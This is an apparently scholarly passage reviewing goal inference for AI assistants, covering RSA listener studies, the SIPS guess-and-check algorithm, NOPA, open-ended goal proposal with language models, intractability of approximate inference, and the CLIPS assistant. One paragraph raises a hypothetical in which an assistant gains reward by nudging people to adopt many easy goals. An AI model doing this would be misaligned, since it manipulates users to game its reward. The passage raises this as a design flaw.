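The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Individual scores in the larger study varied continuously, and some people did better on the complex puzzles than on the simple ones, which none of the models predicts. Nobody in the middle group explained their choices by counting the words available to a careless speaker. Those who explained their reasoning correctly asked what the speaker would have said instead, but managed this only in the simple puzzles. Still, a large minority in both studies interpreted the words literally. Neither study looked for listeners who reason more deeply than those in the table's last row.

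Duff and colleagues argue that these results reflect effort more than ability. People do little better than chance when they see only one complex puzzle, but they improve somewhat over many rounds. In the model Duff and colleagues propose, people start with the easiest strategy and try a more demanding one when it fails. In a preregistered experiment, people who kept looking for a solution longer also gave more pragmatic answers, which supports part of the model.

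Most of this evidence is about listeners, while an assistant mainly needs to know how people choose their words and actions. Franke and Degen also tested speakers, but found weaker evidence that they fall into several distinct types. An assistant could infer the person's level together with the goal. Goodman and Frank describe an extension of the RSA model that does this for any uncertain feature of the speaker, such as their knowledge or the topic they have in mind. This requires a separate hypothesis for each combination of goal and level, so four gems and three levels make twelve hypotheses instead of four.

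## What can be done when there are too many possible goals to list?

The inference methods described so far check every possible goal. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express the amount of work this takes as a product:

work for exact inference ∝ G × B × T

Considering every possible goal takes G × B × T search steps. G is the number of possible goals, B is the planning budget, and T is the number of actions the observer has seen. The budget is the number of search steps the observer spends per action simulating how someone with a given goal would plan. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and ten actions, the total is 800,000 steps. Considering only two goals would take 2,000.

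The work grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but that number often grows exponentially with something else. If a person might want any combination of several items, each additional item doubles it:

| Items | Possible goals | Search steps (B = 100, T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a million |
| 20 | about a million | about a billion |
| 30 | about a billion | about a trillion |

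Instead of listing every goal, an assistant can consider a few at a time, but it needs some way to come up with the right ones. Faster planning doesn't help much, since a planner that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items.

### Guess first, then check

If someone has just boiled a kettle, tea comes to mind before most other things they might want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people know which subgoals tend to go together, so one completed subgoal quickly suggests a whole goal. They added this idea to SIPS, their particle filter for short lists of goals, and tested it on a game called Block Words. One player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, with parts of the word as subgoals, and an observer tries to guess the word from the first few moves.

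The program keeps at most N hypotheses. After each action, it does the following:

1. It proposes N new words. It usually takes the tower that the person has just added to and completes it using statistics about which letters occur together in English. If the tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program considers whether the person was digging for a block underneath.
2. For each new word, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned from the start. The word's weight is P(word) × P(actions | word) / Q(word), where Q is the probability of proposing it.
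3. It multiplies the weight of each older hypothesis by the probability of the latest action under that hypothesis.
4. It draws N hypotheses at random from the whole collection, favouring those with high weights, and merges any duplicates.

Dividing by Q corrects for how likely the program was to propose the word. Suppose two words are equally common and explain the actions equally well, but the program proposes one of them six times as often. Each proposal of that word counts a sixth as much, so over many runs the two words get about the same total weight.

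The weights matter because a word can fit the letters well without explaining the person's moves. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the person puts *i* on top of *nk*, and the program proposes "pink". Then the person puts *t* on top of *p*. Judging by the letters alone, *p* is still a likely way to complete *ink*, but someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the block they need next. If picking up a block and putting it down count as separate moves, picking up *t* and placing it on *p* each make the task two moves longer than necessary. With β = 1, as in the experiment, each of these moves is about 7.4 times less likely than the best one. Together they reduce the weight of "pink" by a factor of roughly 55 compared with a word for which both moves were sensible, so the program will probably drop it in the fourth step.

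Following two hypotheses takes more than the 2,000 search steps calculated above, because the program has to simulate each new hypothesis from the beginning. In the worst case it takes about 13,000 steps, though the program can reuse much of its earlier work. On a laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action, and following two hypotheses took 0.08 seconds.

### The Block Words experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 people eight scenarios each, out of a total of 16. The participants knew only that the word had three to eight letters and that the available blocks could spell it. At several points they typed in as many guesses as they liked and removed those they no longer believed. The scenarios were of four kinds:

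- In "bottom-up friendly" scenarios, completing the visible letters is enough to find the word.
- In scenarios with "irrational alternatives", some obvious completions make no sense given the person's moves, as with "pink".
- In "garden paths", the first moves suggest a wrong word because they only prepare for the right one.
- In the last group, the word is long or uncommon, such as "wizard" or "chump".

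The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three programs. The first performed exact inference over every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scenario). The second was open-ended SIPS. The third proposed completions without checking them against the person's plans.

The similarity score in the table is the overlap between two sets of beliefs divided by their union. It is 1 for identical beliefs and 0 for beliefs with no word in common. Two observers who agree on half of their probability score 0.33. The first column compares random halves of the participants with each other, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report these scores:

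| Scenarios | People with each other | SIPS, 2 hypotheses | Exact inference | Proposals only, 2 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Garden paths | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Uncommon words | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

SIPS resembled people most closely in every group. In one of the garden paths, the word is "mother", but the early moves look like the beginning of "atom" or "custom". Halfway through, both people and SIPS still gave a lot of weight to those two words. The program without checking had already dropped them, because it keeps no earlier guesses. With more hypotheses, SIPS recovers from such false starts faster than people do.

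A perfect model of the average participant should score at least 0.44, since that is how well one half of the participants predicts the other. SIPS closes about a third of the gap between exact inference and that score, so people's guesses share substantial patterns that the model doesn't capture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that word frequencies in ordinary text differ from what people think of in a word game, and that people may forget earlier moves and keep their guesses for longer than the model does. The researchers also chose the model's settings to match these same participants, so small differences between the programs may not mean much. The experiment is decent evidence that people combine quick guesses with some checking, but weaker evidence that they use this algorithm.

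For an assistant, finding the goal matters more than resembling people. Over all points in a scenario, people gave the correct word an average probability of 0.14, exact inference gave it 0.15, and SIPS gave it between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the number of hypotheses. These averages are low because they include the early guesses, when many words were still possible.

An approximation can score higher than exact inference because this measure rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports one word at 60% and another at 40%, an observer who believes exactly that scores 0.52 on average, while one who is certain of the first word scores 0.6. The result shows that SIPS loses little by ignoring most words, but not that its probabilities are as reliable as those from exact inference. In the four-gem example, the assistant needed reliable probabilities to decide whether to fetch a key or wait.

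With two hypotheses, the probability that SIPS gave to the correct word also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is larger than its average. An assistant helping one person gets only one run, so it can't rely on the average. With twenty hypotheses, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 and SIPS still takes less than half a second per action, so twenty seems the better choice in practice, even though two fit the human data best.

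### Goals that never come up

SIPS can't infer a goal that it never proposes. When the word was "chump", the moves suggested that "jump" and "hump" were likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability before the last block was in place. Most people didn't think of it until the word was complete, and SIPS with two hypotheses didn't propose it until then either.

If the program proposes the right goal with probability q each time, the probability that it never proposes that goal in k attempts is (1 − q)ᵏ. With two proposals after each of ten actions, k is 20, and the program misses a goal with q = 0.2 about 1% of the time and a goal with q = 0.01 82% of the time. With 50 proposals per action, it misses the goal with q = 0.01 less than 1% of the time. More samples can therefore make up for a mediocre source of proposals, unless that source gives the right goal a probability of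 zero.

The tests with weaker proposals are consistent with this. When the program completed a random tower instead of the latest one, its unchecked guesses gave the correct word an average probability of 0.07. Checking the guesses by inverse planning raised that average to 0.12 with two hypotheses and 0.16 with fifty.

Block Words is a favourable case. A dictionary contains every possible goal, and half a word is a strong hint about the other half. In most situations where people want help, somebody has to supply the equivalent of the dictionary and the letter statistics. The experiment was also purely about watching. (Whether sampling can escape the worst-case hardness of inference is a further question.)

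A missing goal is especially dangerous for an assistant because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list. Suppose an assistant starts with two goals it considers equally likely, and the person's actions have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a hundred million under the second. Neither goal explains the actions well, but after the assistant rescales the probabilities to sum to one, it is 99% sure of the first.

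### Dividing goals into parts

Another way to deal with a huge set of goals is to use its structure. If a person might want any combination of thirty gems, an assistant can store one probability for each gem instead of a billion probabilities for the combinations. Researchers call such a belief factored. (The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, predicts each block of the house separately.)

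A factored belief loses information about which parts belong together. Suppose someone is setting the table for either two or three people, and both are equally likely. The assistant stores a 50% chance of two plates and a 50% chance of two forks. If it treats these probabilities as independent, it gets a 25% chance that the person wants two plates and three forks. Planning for each part separately may not work either, since the best route to both a red and a blue gem may begin differently from the best route to either one alone.

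*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used the parts of goals differently, in simulated apartments where an assistant helps with housework. Each goal is a list of relations and counts, such as three plates and three forks on the kitchen table. The test included 661 goals, from setting the table to stocking the fridge. A neural network looks at what has changed in the apartment and proposes 20 complete goals, so plates and forks stay together. The program then predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal and rejects the goal if the person does something else. A mistake by the person can make the program reject the right goal, but that goal can return because the program draws 20 new goals when it has rejected all the old ones or the 15 steps are over.

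The assistant then looks for subgoals that many of the remaining goals have in common. If the person has picked up two forks, it may be clear that they will need two plates but not whether they are setting the kitchen table or the coffee table. The assistant fetches the plates and hands them to the person. It scores each subgoal by multiplying the fraction of hypotheses that include it by the number of steps it would save the person, then subtracting penalties for the assistant's effort and any mess. A subgoal that appears in 15 of 20 hypotheses and saves eight steps is worth six steps before the penalties. The assistant can therefore help long before it knows the whole goal, without planning over all 661 goals.

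Puig and colleagues found that the assistant sped up the work less without the inverse-planning check, and that its goal inference was much worse when it proposed goals at random. Both parts of the guess-and-check method therefore matter for helping as well as for watching. In a small test with ten people, the full method also did better than an assistant that acted on the network's single best guess. However, the network had trained on up to 6,000 examples of the same five kinds of task, so it had already learned roughly which goals to propose.

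Hierarchy can also reduce the number of comparisons. If there are ten cuisines with ten dishes each, and each dish has ten variants, an assistant that settles the cuisine first, then the dish, then the variant compares 30 options instead of 1,000. But it has to score "Italian" before choosing a dish. A correct score averages over all 100 Italian variants, which brings back most of the computation, while judging the cuisine by one typical dish may rule out the right cuisine. According to the review of earlier research in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, hierarchical methods have extended goal inference to longer tasks, but still with finite sets of goals.

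### Goals without a list

Most methods for recognising goals still start from a fixed list. *WoRD* (2026), which infers where someone is heading, requires all the candidate destinations in advance and describes this as standard in the field. If the true destination is missing, its estimate at least becomes more uncertain, whereas an earlier method assigns high confidence to a wrong one.

Several groups now use language models to propose goals, since these models contain some information about what people do in kitchens and shops. *AutoToM* (2025), for instance, samples hypotheses about a person's mind from a language model, removes spurious ones and applies Bayesian inference to the rest. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an "open-universe" assistance game, which replaces the single fixed goal θ with a set of goals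 that can grow and shrink. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies.

This is closer to how people talk about what they want, but it loses a useful property of the original game: that the assistant can't influence the goal. If goals can change in response to the assistant's actions, and the reward counts satisfied goals, the assistant could in principle increase its reward by encouraging people to adopt many easy goals.

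Ma and colleagues state that exact inference in their game is intractable, and they do not claim that their method, GOOD, is optimal. A language model proposes sets of goals, then compares them in pairs, judging which is more likely given the conversation. The program keeps the sets that win most often. Unlike the weights in SIPS, these win rates don't come from a model of how the person plans, so they are only as reliable as the language model's judgment.

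Simulated cooking experiments in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language* give an idea of how much worse a robot does without a list of possible goals. A simulated person prepared one of 30 recipes, in about 23 steps on average, and the robot either had the list of recipes or didn't. The table shows the average number of unnecessary steps over 967 runs. BALI, the paper's method, uses both the person's words and their actions.

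| Method | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| GOOD, which uses only dialogue | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Every method made at least twice as many mistakes without the list of possible goals. Switching from GOOD to BALI, which also takes the person's actions into account, saved about as many steps as giving GOOD the list. But the recipes were for ordinary dishes like pasta and smoothies, which any language model is likely to propose, and the simulated cooks never made mistakes. In the real-world trials, BALI also needed 12 to 14 seconds per step, which is slow for someone who is cooking.

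Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, used a particle filter for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes short-term goals such as "open the oven", and the program has to decide how many proposals are enough. It uses a formula known as the Good–Turing estimator:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals)

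If only two of 40 proposals appear just once, the estimated coverage is 0.95, and the program stops collecting more. It drops those two and weights the other goals by how often they were proposed. The formula estimates how likely the next proposal is to be a goal the language model has already proposed. It doesn't measure how likely the list is to include what the person wants, and a language model that always proposes the same three wrong goals would reach a coverage of 1.

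For that case, Fu and colleagues added a safeguard. The program compares the person's joystick movements with those that would serve each proposed goal. If the person's movements point away from every goal, the robot stops helping, leaves the person in full control and prompts the language model for new goals. In a study with 12 people, participants took about as long with this assistant as when steering the arm alone, but they spent less of that time steering, and 11 of them preferred it to the alternatives. The benefit was modest, though a missing goal also did little harm because the person could always finish the task without help.

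Another approach is to do most of the computation before the assistant starts helping anyone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindZero* that searching through hypotheses takes too long for live assistance, so they train a language model to produce a short list of goals with probabilities in a single pass. During training, the model receives a higher reward when its goals are plausible before the actions are observed and make those actions likely, and when it spreads its probability over several goals. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. Training therefore requires recordings of what people did, but no labels for what they wanted.

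Zhang and colleagues report that, in a grid world and in simulated households, small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than methods that search during the task. Planning is still needed during training, when a planner or another language model has to score each goal. Like the network of Puig and colleagues, the trained model learns what to propose from the situations it has practised on.

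All of these systems describe a goal as something to achieve, such as a word, a dish or a set table. *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents goals as short programs that compute a reward. These programs can express much more, but the method for inferring them from demonstrations is so far a proof of concept.

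## Does approximate inference escape the hardness results?

Many cognitive scientists think the mind copes with hard inference problems by approximating, for example by following a few good guesses instead of checking every goal. If they are right, proofs about exact inference might have little bearing on people, or on assistants modelled on them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that approximating Bayesian inference is also NP-hard if the inputs are unrestricted.

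An extreme case shows why. Suppose a person may or may not have each of thirty goals, and does something that makes sense only if their goals satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Every combination of goals that breaks a condition then has zero probability. An assistant that accepts any explanation at least a millionth as probable as the best one still has to find a combination that meets all the conditions, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Lowering the threshold to a billionth doesn't help, because it still rules out every combination with zero probability.

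Real people are less strict than this. A Boltzmann-rational person might do anything under any goal, so no combination of goal and actions has zero probability. But many noisy observations can be about as conclusive as a single certain one. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, approximate inference stays NP-hard with this kind of noise, and sampling becomes reliably fast only if there are also few observations and the required precision is modest.

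Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but they argue that an algorithm can do both only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. The main question is then what those inputs have in common, and saying that people approximate doesn't answer it.

### What "approximate" can mean

Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish three standards that researchers often conflate. Suppose someone starts to cook, and the best explanation of their actions so far, that they are making pasta for four without meat, has a probability of 0.30.

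- An explanation can be close in probability. "Curry for two with meat" qualifies if its probability is 0.28, although it differs from the best explanation in every respect.
- It can be close in content. "Pasta for four with meat" qualifies, even if its probability is only 0.01.
- A method can be probably right, which means that it usually returns the best explanation but has a small chance of returning something else, with no limit on how bad that is.

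An assistant that gets an explanation of the second kind can at least lay the right number of places.

Approximation makes some hard problems easy. In the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a fast algorithm can get within any desired margin of the best answer. But approximate inference remains hard in general Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, together with their probabilities. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) collects results showing that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the best, or one that matches the most probable explanation on even a single variable. A fast method that is probably right would mean that randomised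 algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists consider highly unlikely.

Kwisthout also considers a fourth standard, that the explanation be among the m best, and rules it out by adding an irrelevant goal with m equally likely values. If m is ten, the goal could be which of ten tunes the cook plans to hum. The ten best explanations then all describe the same dinner, so finding any of them means finding the best dinner.

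Exact inference is fast if each variable has few possible values and the network has a low tree-width (roughly, its connections are local). Kwisthout proved, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that general methods for getting close in probability, content or rank also need a low tree-width to be fast. Methods that probably give the right answer can sometimes be fast without it, but Kwisthout's example is only a single yes-or-no question with no observations, where one answer is much more probable than the other.

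### How many samples it takes

For that question, a program can simulate many cases and take a majority vote. If each sample gives the right answer with probability q, the number of samples that keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below δ is:

N = ln(1/√δ) / (q − ½)²

| Probability that one sample is right | Samples for a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 231 |
| 0.51 | about 23,000 |
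| 0.501 | about 2.3 million |

But the margin above one half can shrink exponentially as the network grows. If each additional variable halves the margin, it also quadruples the number of samples needed. With a margin of 2⁻²⁰, the vote takes about 2.5 trillion samples.

Observations can also make sampling slow. The simplest method simulates people with random goals and keeps only those who do exactly what the real person did. If each step has a one-in-three chance of matching, about one simulation in 59,000 matches a ten-step sequence, and one in 3.5 billion matches a twenty-step sequence. Particle filters reduce this problem, but they still depend on having the right goal among their hypotheses.

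### Four demands

Kwisthout and van Rooij ask four things of anyone who claims that a Bayesian model is tractable thanks to approximation:

1. Define precisely what kind of approximation the model uses.
2. If that approximation is itself NP-hard, name the features of the input that are limited in the real situations where people do well.
3. Prove that the approximation is tractable when those features are limited.
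4. Give arguments or evidence that they really are limited.

They illustrate this with a model that looks for the explanation that is best in the most possible situations. A situation is one setting of all the background facts that the observer can't see, such as whether guests are coming. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random situation and finds the best explanation for it, then takes a majority vote. For the first demand, they choose the "probably right" standard. For the second, they name the tree-width, the number of values per variable, and the chance that two random situations lead to different best explanations.

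The number of steps in one round is roughly proportional to cʷ × n, where c is the number of values per variable, w is the tree-width and n is the number of variables. For 100 yes-or-no variables, this formula gives 3,200 steps at a tree-width of 5 and about 110 trillion at a tree-width of 40. A few rounds are enough if most situations lead to the same explanation.

Their case that the fourth demand is met is weaker. They note that keeping the tree-width low helps prevent overfitting in machine learning, and suggest that human learning may work similarly. But they know of no study confirming that background facts usually make little difference to people's explanations. So even this worked example is incomplete, which shows how hard the fourth demand is to meet.

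### Which restrictions make goal inference easy

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues analysed inverse planning itself in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (2013). Zeppi and Blokpoel describe the model and the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (2017). The model is a network with variables for states, actions and goals. The observer sees the states and actions and must find the most probable combination of values for all the goal variables. For the cook, one goal variable could be the dish and another the number of guests.

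This problem is NP-hard in general. Blokpoel and colleagues examined five features of the input that might make it easier when they are small:

| Feature | For the cook |
|---|---|
| Observed actions | How many steps the observer has seen |
| Values per action | How many things the cook could do at each step |
| Goal variables | How many separate aims the cook may be pursuing at once |
| Values per goal | How many dishes the cook might be making |
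| Improbability of the best explanation (1 − p) | How much doubt remains about the best combination |

Only some combinations of restrictions are enough:

| What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, values per action and goal variables | No |
| Observed actions, values per action and values per goal | No |
| Goal variables and values per goal | Yes |
| Values per goal and improbability of the best explanation | Yes |

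No single restriction is known to make inference tractable. No one has proved whether limiting the improbability of the best explanation is enough on its own, though Zeppi and Blokpoel think it prudent to assume that it isn't. Short, simple behaviour doesn't make inference easy, because a huge number of combinations of goals could explain even a single action.

These results are consistent with the formula for the work required by exact inference, which grows in proportion to the number of complete goals. Because k goal variables with g values each can be combined into gᵏ complete goals, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. Block Words has in effect one goal variable, the word, with at most 807 values, so a program can check them all. Thirty gems that a person may or may not want are thirty variables with two values each, which makes over a billion combinations.

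The formula also helps interpret the first "no" in the table. Three goal variables with 100 values each have a million combinations, and with 1,000 values each they have a billion. If a program can evaluate each combination quickly, its running time grows like the cube of g, which is polynomial. Fixed-parameter tractability is stricter because the exponent must not rise with the number of goal variables. So a few goal variables with many values are easier to handle than many goal variables with two values each.

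### When the person is sending a message

Suppose someone carrying a stack of plates nods at a door, hoping the assistant will open it. They want to convey a message and also to get other things done. Van Rooij and colleagues treat these as two sets of goals and analyse both the sender's task and the receiver's.

The receiver's task is tractable if the sender has few other goals and either conveys few messages at once or makes one interpretation much more probable than the rest. A clear signal is not enough when the sender may have many other goals, because the receiver has to judge it against every combination of them. With twenty possible other goals, there are about a million combinations. If the person puts the plates down and only points at the door, a clear signal is enough.

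The sender's task is harder. It remains intractable even when there are few messages and few other goals, but becomes tractable if the sequence of actions is also short. The sender can then try every sequence and simulate how the receiver would interpret it. With five possible actions, there are 625 sequences of four actions but almost ten million sequences of ten. This is a problem for assistants that expect people to choose their actions as signals, such as the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues, because people may be able to do that for a nod or a first move but not for a whole afternoon of cooking.

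In both models, the receiver sees all the relevant states and actions, and both sides know which goals are possible and how likely each goal is to lead to a given action. Van Rooij and colleagues admit that this "sweeps a considerable amount of computational complexity under the rug". But the models do predict that people will slow down, make more mistakes or show more brain activity once two of the three quantities that matter to the receiver become large. An experiment that varied these quantities separately could test this prediction and provide the kind of evidence needed to meet the fourth demand.

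People can also sort out a misunderstanding after it happens. Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) study this with simulations and complexity analysis in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*. A listener who can ask "which one?" may not need to reason so deeply about why the speaker chose a particular word.

### Could a shared culture supply the restrictions?

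The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has proposed that people make one another easier to understand by imitating each other, teaching their children and enforcing norms. On this "mindshaping" hypothesis, people can infer goals quickly mainly because of their social environment, and only partly because of their own cognition. Zeppi and Blokpoel checked which of the five features these processes could keep small.

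Rituals could limit the number of actions an observer has to interpret, although much of everyday life isn't ritualised. Norms and imitation could limit the actions available to people, habits could limit how many goals they pursue at once, and teaching could make it clearer which goal an action serves. But Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known process of this kind that limits the number of values per goal, and both tractable cases require that limit. Shared goals don't provide it, because the shared set can still be enormous.

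They conclude that either some cultural process remains to be discovered or people can pick out the few relevant goals. The second option raises the old philosophical problem of how a mind can tell what is relevant without first considering everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' guess-and-check program is a partial answer for one game, because half a word brings only a few completions to mind.

The designer of an assistant can impose the missing limit by restricting the goals it considers. For example, a kitchen robot that knows eight recipes has eight values for its main goal variable. This makes inference fast, but the robot will misunderstand anyone who wants a different dish.

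### The case for sampling

Defenders of sampling often appeal to resource rationality, the idea that minds make the best use of limited time and memory. On this view, people should be judged against the best inference they can make within those limits, and an algorithm's failures on contrived inputs matter little if it makes good proposals on typical ones. The Block Words experiment supports this to some extent, since the sampling model matched people's guesses better than exact inference did, with a fraction of the computation.

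Kwisthout and van Rooij accept that a few samples are enough in certain situations, but they want an account of which situations these are. So far, the phrase "typical inputs" only labels them. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, make a similar complaint about heuristics. If a fast heuristic gave the model's answer on every input, the model's problem would not be intractable. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it doesn't explain how people compute what the model describes. They recommend revising the model. This matters less to an engineer, because an assistant can help without matching any particular model.

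*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* challenges resource rationality. If people have an efficient way of thinking that suits their environment, evolution presumably produced it, and the paper argues that this only moves the intractability from the mind to evolution. This seems right as a point about explanation, but it is less worrying for someone building an assistant, who may be glad to move the work to training. Training can include a long search that would be impractical while the assistant is helping someone, though nothing guarantees that the training will succeed.

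Another defence is that people only behave as if they performed Bayesian calculations. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine whether this avoids the intractability problem. Even if it works in psychology, it doesn't help an assistant, which has to actually compute its answer.

Philosophers are still debating this. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, thinks it is a mistake to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, on a reasonable understanding of approximation. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends optimal models on different grounds. Researchers can use systematic differences between ideal and observed behaviour to discover unknown limits of the mind, then build those limits into a better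 model. The move from modelling people as perfect planners to modelling them as planners with a limited search budget fits this pattern. A model can be useful in this way even if nobody could run it on a realistic problem.

### Do any assistants meet the four demands?

The folder assistant of Fern and colleagues comes fairly close. Their entropy bound limits the number of rejected offers under stated conditions, and they tested a similar assistant on real requests. But inference was never intractable here, because there were only 226 folders and a program could go through them all.

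None of the assistants with open-ended goals described so far meets all four demands. Their developers report results on certain household or cooking tasks, which are useful evidence about those tasks but don't identify the features that made the tasks easy. The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observes without helping, but its inference is the best documented, with data from 100 people and a clear account of where the proposals come from. The evidence for its speed and accuracy is limited to measurements in one word game, without a proof that covers other situations.

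Part of such a proof could go as follows. Suppose that, in every situation, each proposal has a probability of at least r of being the best explanation. The chance of missing the best explanation then shrinks exponentially with the number of proposals, as in Block Words. If the program can also score each proposal exactly within a fixed planning budget, it is probably right in Kwisthout and van Rooij's sense, and its running time depends on r and not on the number of possible goals.

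This would meet the first three demands but put nearly all the difficulty into r. Meeting the fourth would require measuring r where the assistant will work, for example by checking how often its proposals include what people in real kitchens turn out to want. The result would also cover only inference, and choosing the best action under the remaining uncertainty is PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

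## How well does an assistant built on these cognitive models work?

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) is the most direct attempt to solve an assistance game with cognitive models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the puzzle behind the four-gem example for this assistant. CLIPS infers a person's goal from what they do and say, then helps based on its belief about that goal. It approximates a solution to the game by fixing a model of the human and simplifying the resulting assistance POMDP until it is small enough to solve.

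### One plan for two players

CLIPS assumes that the human makes one plan for both players, as if both knew the goal, then carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. The idea comes from research on joint intentionality, people's capacity to act together toward a common aim without constantly modeling each other's thoughts. This assumption removes the nested reasoning in Fisac and colleagues' method, where the human plans around what the assistant believes. The value of an action therefore depends only on the goal and the visible state, so the assistant solves one ordinary planning problem for each goal.

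*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) first tested this simplification with outside observers. The researchers showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot collecting a gem together, and half of them also saw what the human had asked the robot to do. When the requests were included, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96. The researchers concede that the model is peculiar, because a human whose partner already shares the plan has no reason to talk about it. They defend it as an approximation that takes less computation than the full reasoning.

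The simplification also removes the user's reason to teach by example. Someone who thinks the assistant knows the goal won't choose a route to make that goal clearer, so CLIPS's user model can't predict the informative first moves that Kumar and Steyvers observed.

### Planning close to the current state

Like the version of SIPS for open-ended goals, CLIPS estimates the value of each action by searching outwards from the current state, and it reuses the results at the next step. In the gridworld, each search can examine up to about 262,000 states, which is usually enough to find the best plan, so the limit mainly saves computation. The first version of SIPS used a much smaller limit to imitate people who don't think far ahead. CLIPS instead models mistakes with the Boltzmann rule, using 33 possible values of β between 1/8 and 32.

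Search worked less well in simulated households, where it was sometimes slow and sometimes gave unstable values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced it with a formula that counts the items still to be fetched and the movements required. The formula is fast, but somebody had to derive it by hand for that environment.

### Scoring a request

CLIPS imagines that a person produces a request as follows:

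1. They look ahead in their plan and pick out the actions worth mentioning, such as passing a key or unlocking a door. Ordinary steps don't count.
2. They choose up to three of these at random (four in the households). This gives a command such as "assistant passes me a key, and the key is blue".
3. They put the command into words.

A language model handles the last step. Its prompt contains 12 to 18 examples of commands and matching sentences, and it returns the probability that someone with a given command would use the words the person used. The program then adds up the possibilities:

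P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, so CLIPS doesn't need the list of alternative utterances that rational speech act models require. But the speaker in its model mentions actions at random instead of choosing the ones that would best distinguish their goal, so CLIPS captures only part of what makes human requests informative.

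### Why standing still is not evidence

The human's plan covers both players, so it includes a prediction of what the assistant will do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if the assistant compares this prediction with its own past actions, an assistant that has stood still might conclude that the person wants something they can get without help.

Suppose the person wants either the red gem, which they can reach alone, or the blue gem, for which the assistant should fetch a key. The assistant waits at each turn with probability 0.9 under the plan for red and 0.3 under the plan for blue. If it counted its own waiting as evidence of the person's goal, it would favour red by 243 to 1 after waiting for five turns. But it waited only because it didn't know the goal, and now it will probably keep waiting.

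The mistake is to treat the assistant's actions as if they came from the human's plan. The assistant chose them itself, without knowing the goal, so they carry no information about it. In the notation of causal inference, they are interventions, written do(a). The correct update uses only the human's side:

belief in g ∝ P(g) × P(words | plan for g) × P(human's actions | plan for g)

An outside observer watching a team that knows its goal can infer that goal from both players' actions, as Ying and colleagues' model does. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, some earlier models of cooperation applied the observer's formula to the team members themselves.

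### Three red keys

In one test problem, the person asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The made-up numbers below show how CLIPS starts from equal beliefs and combines the request with the steps the person took before it.

| Goal | Probability of the steps | Probability of the request | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
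| Blue | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The steps alone would leave yellow and blue tied at 0.4, and the request alone would leave yellow and red tied at 0.47. Together they make yellow clearly the most likely goal. CLIPS then uses the plan, not the language model, to work out which key the person means, since the command mentions only "a key that is red". Reaching the yellow gem requires the key labelled 2, so CLIPS fetches that one, whereas an assistant that takes the words literally might bring either of the other two.

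CLIPS can also use the plan to fill in what a person leaves out. In another problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

### Acting on the belief

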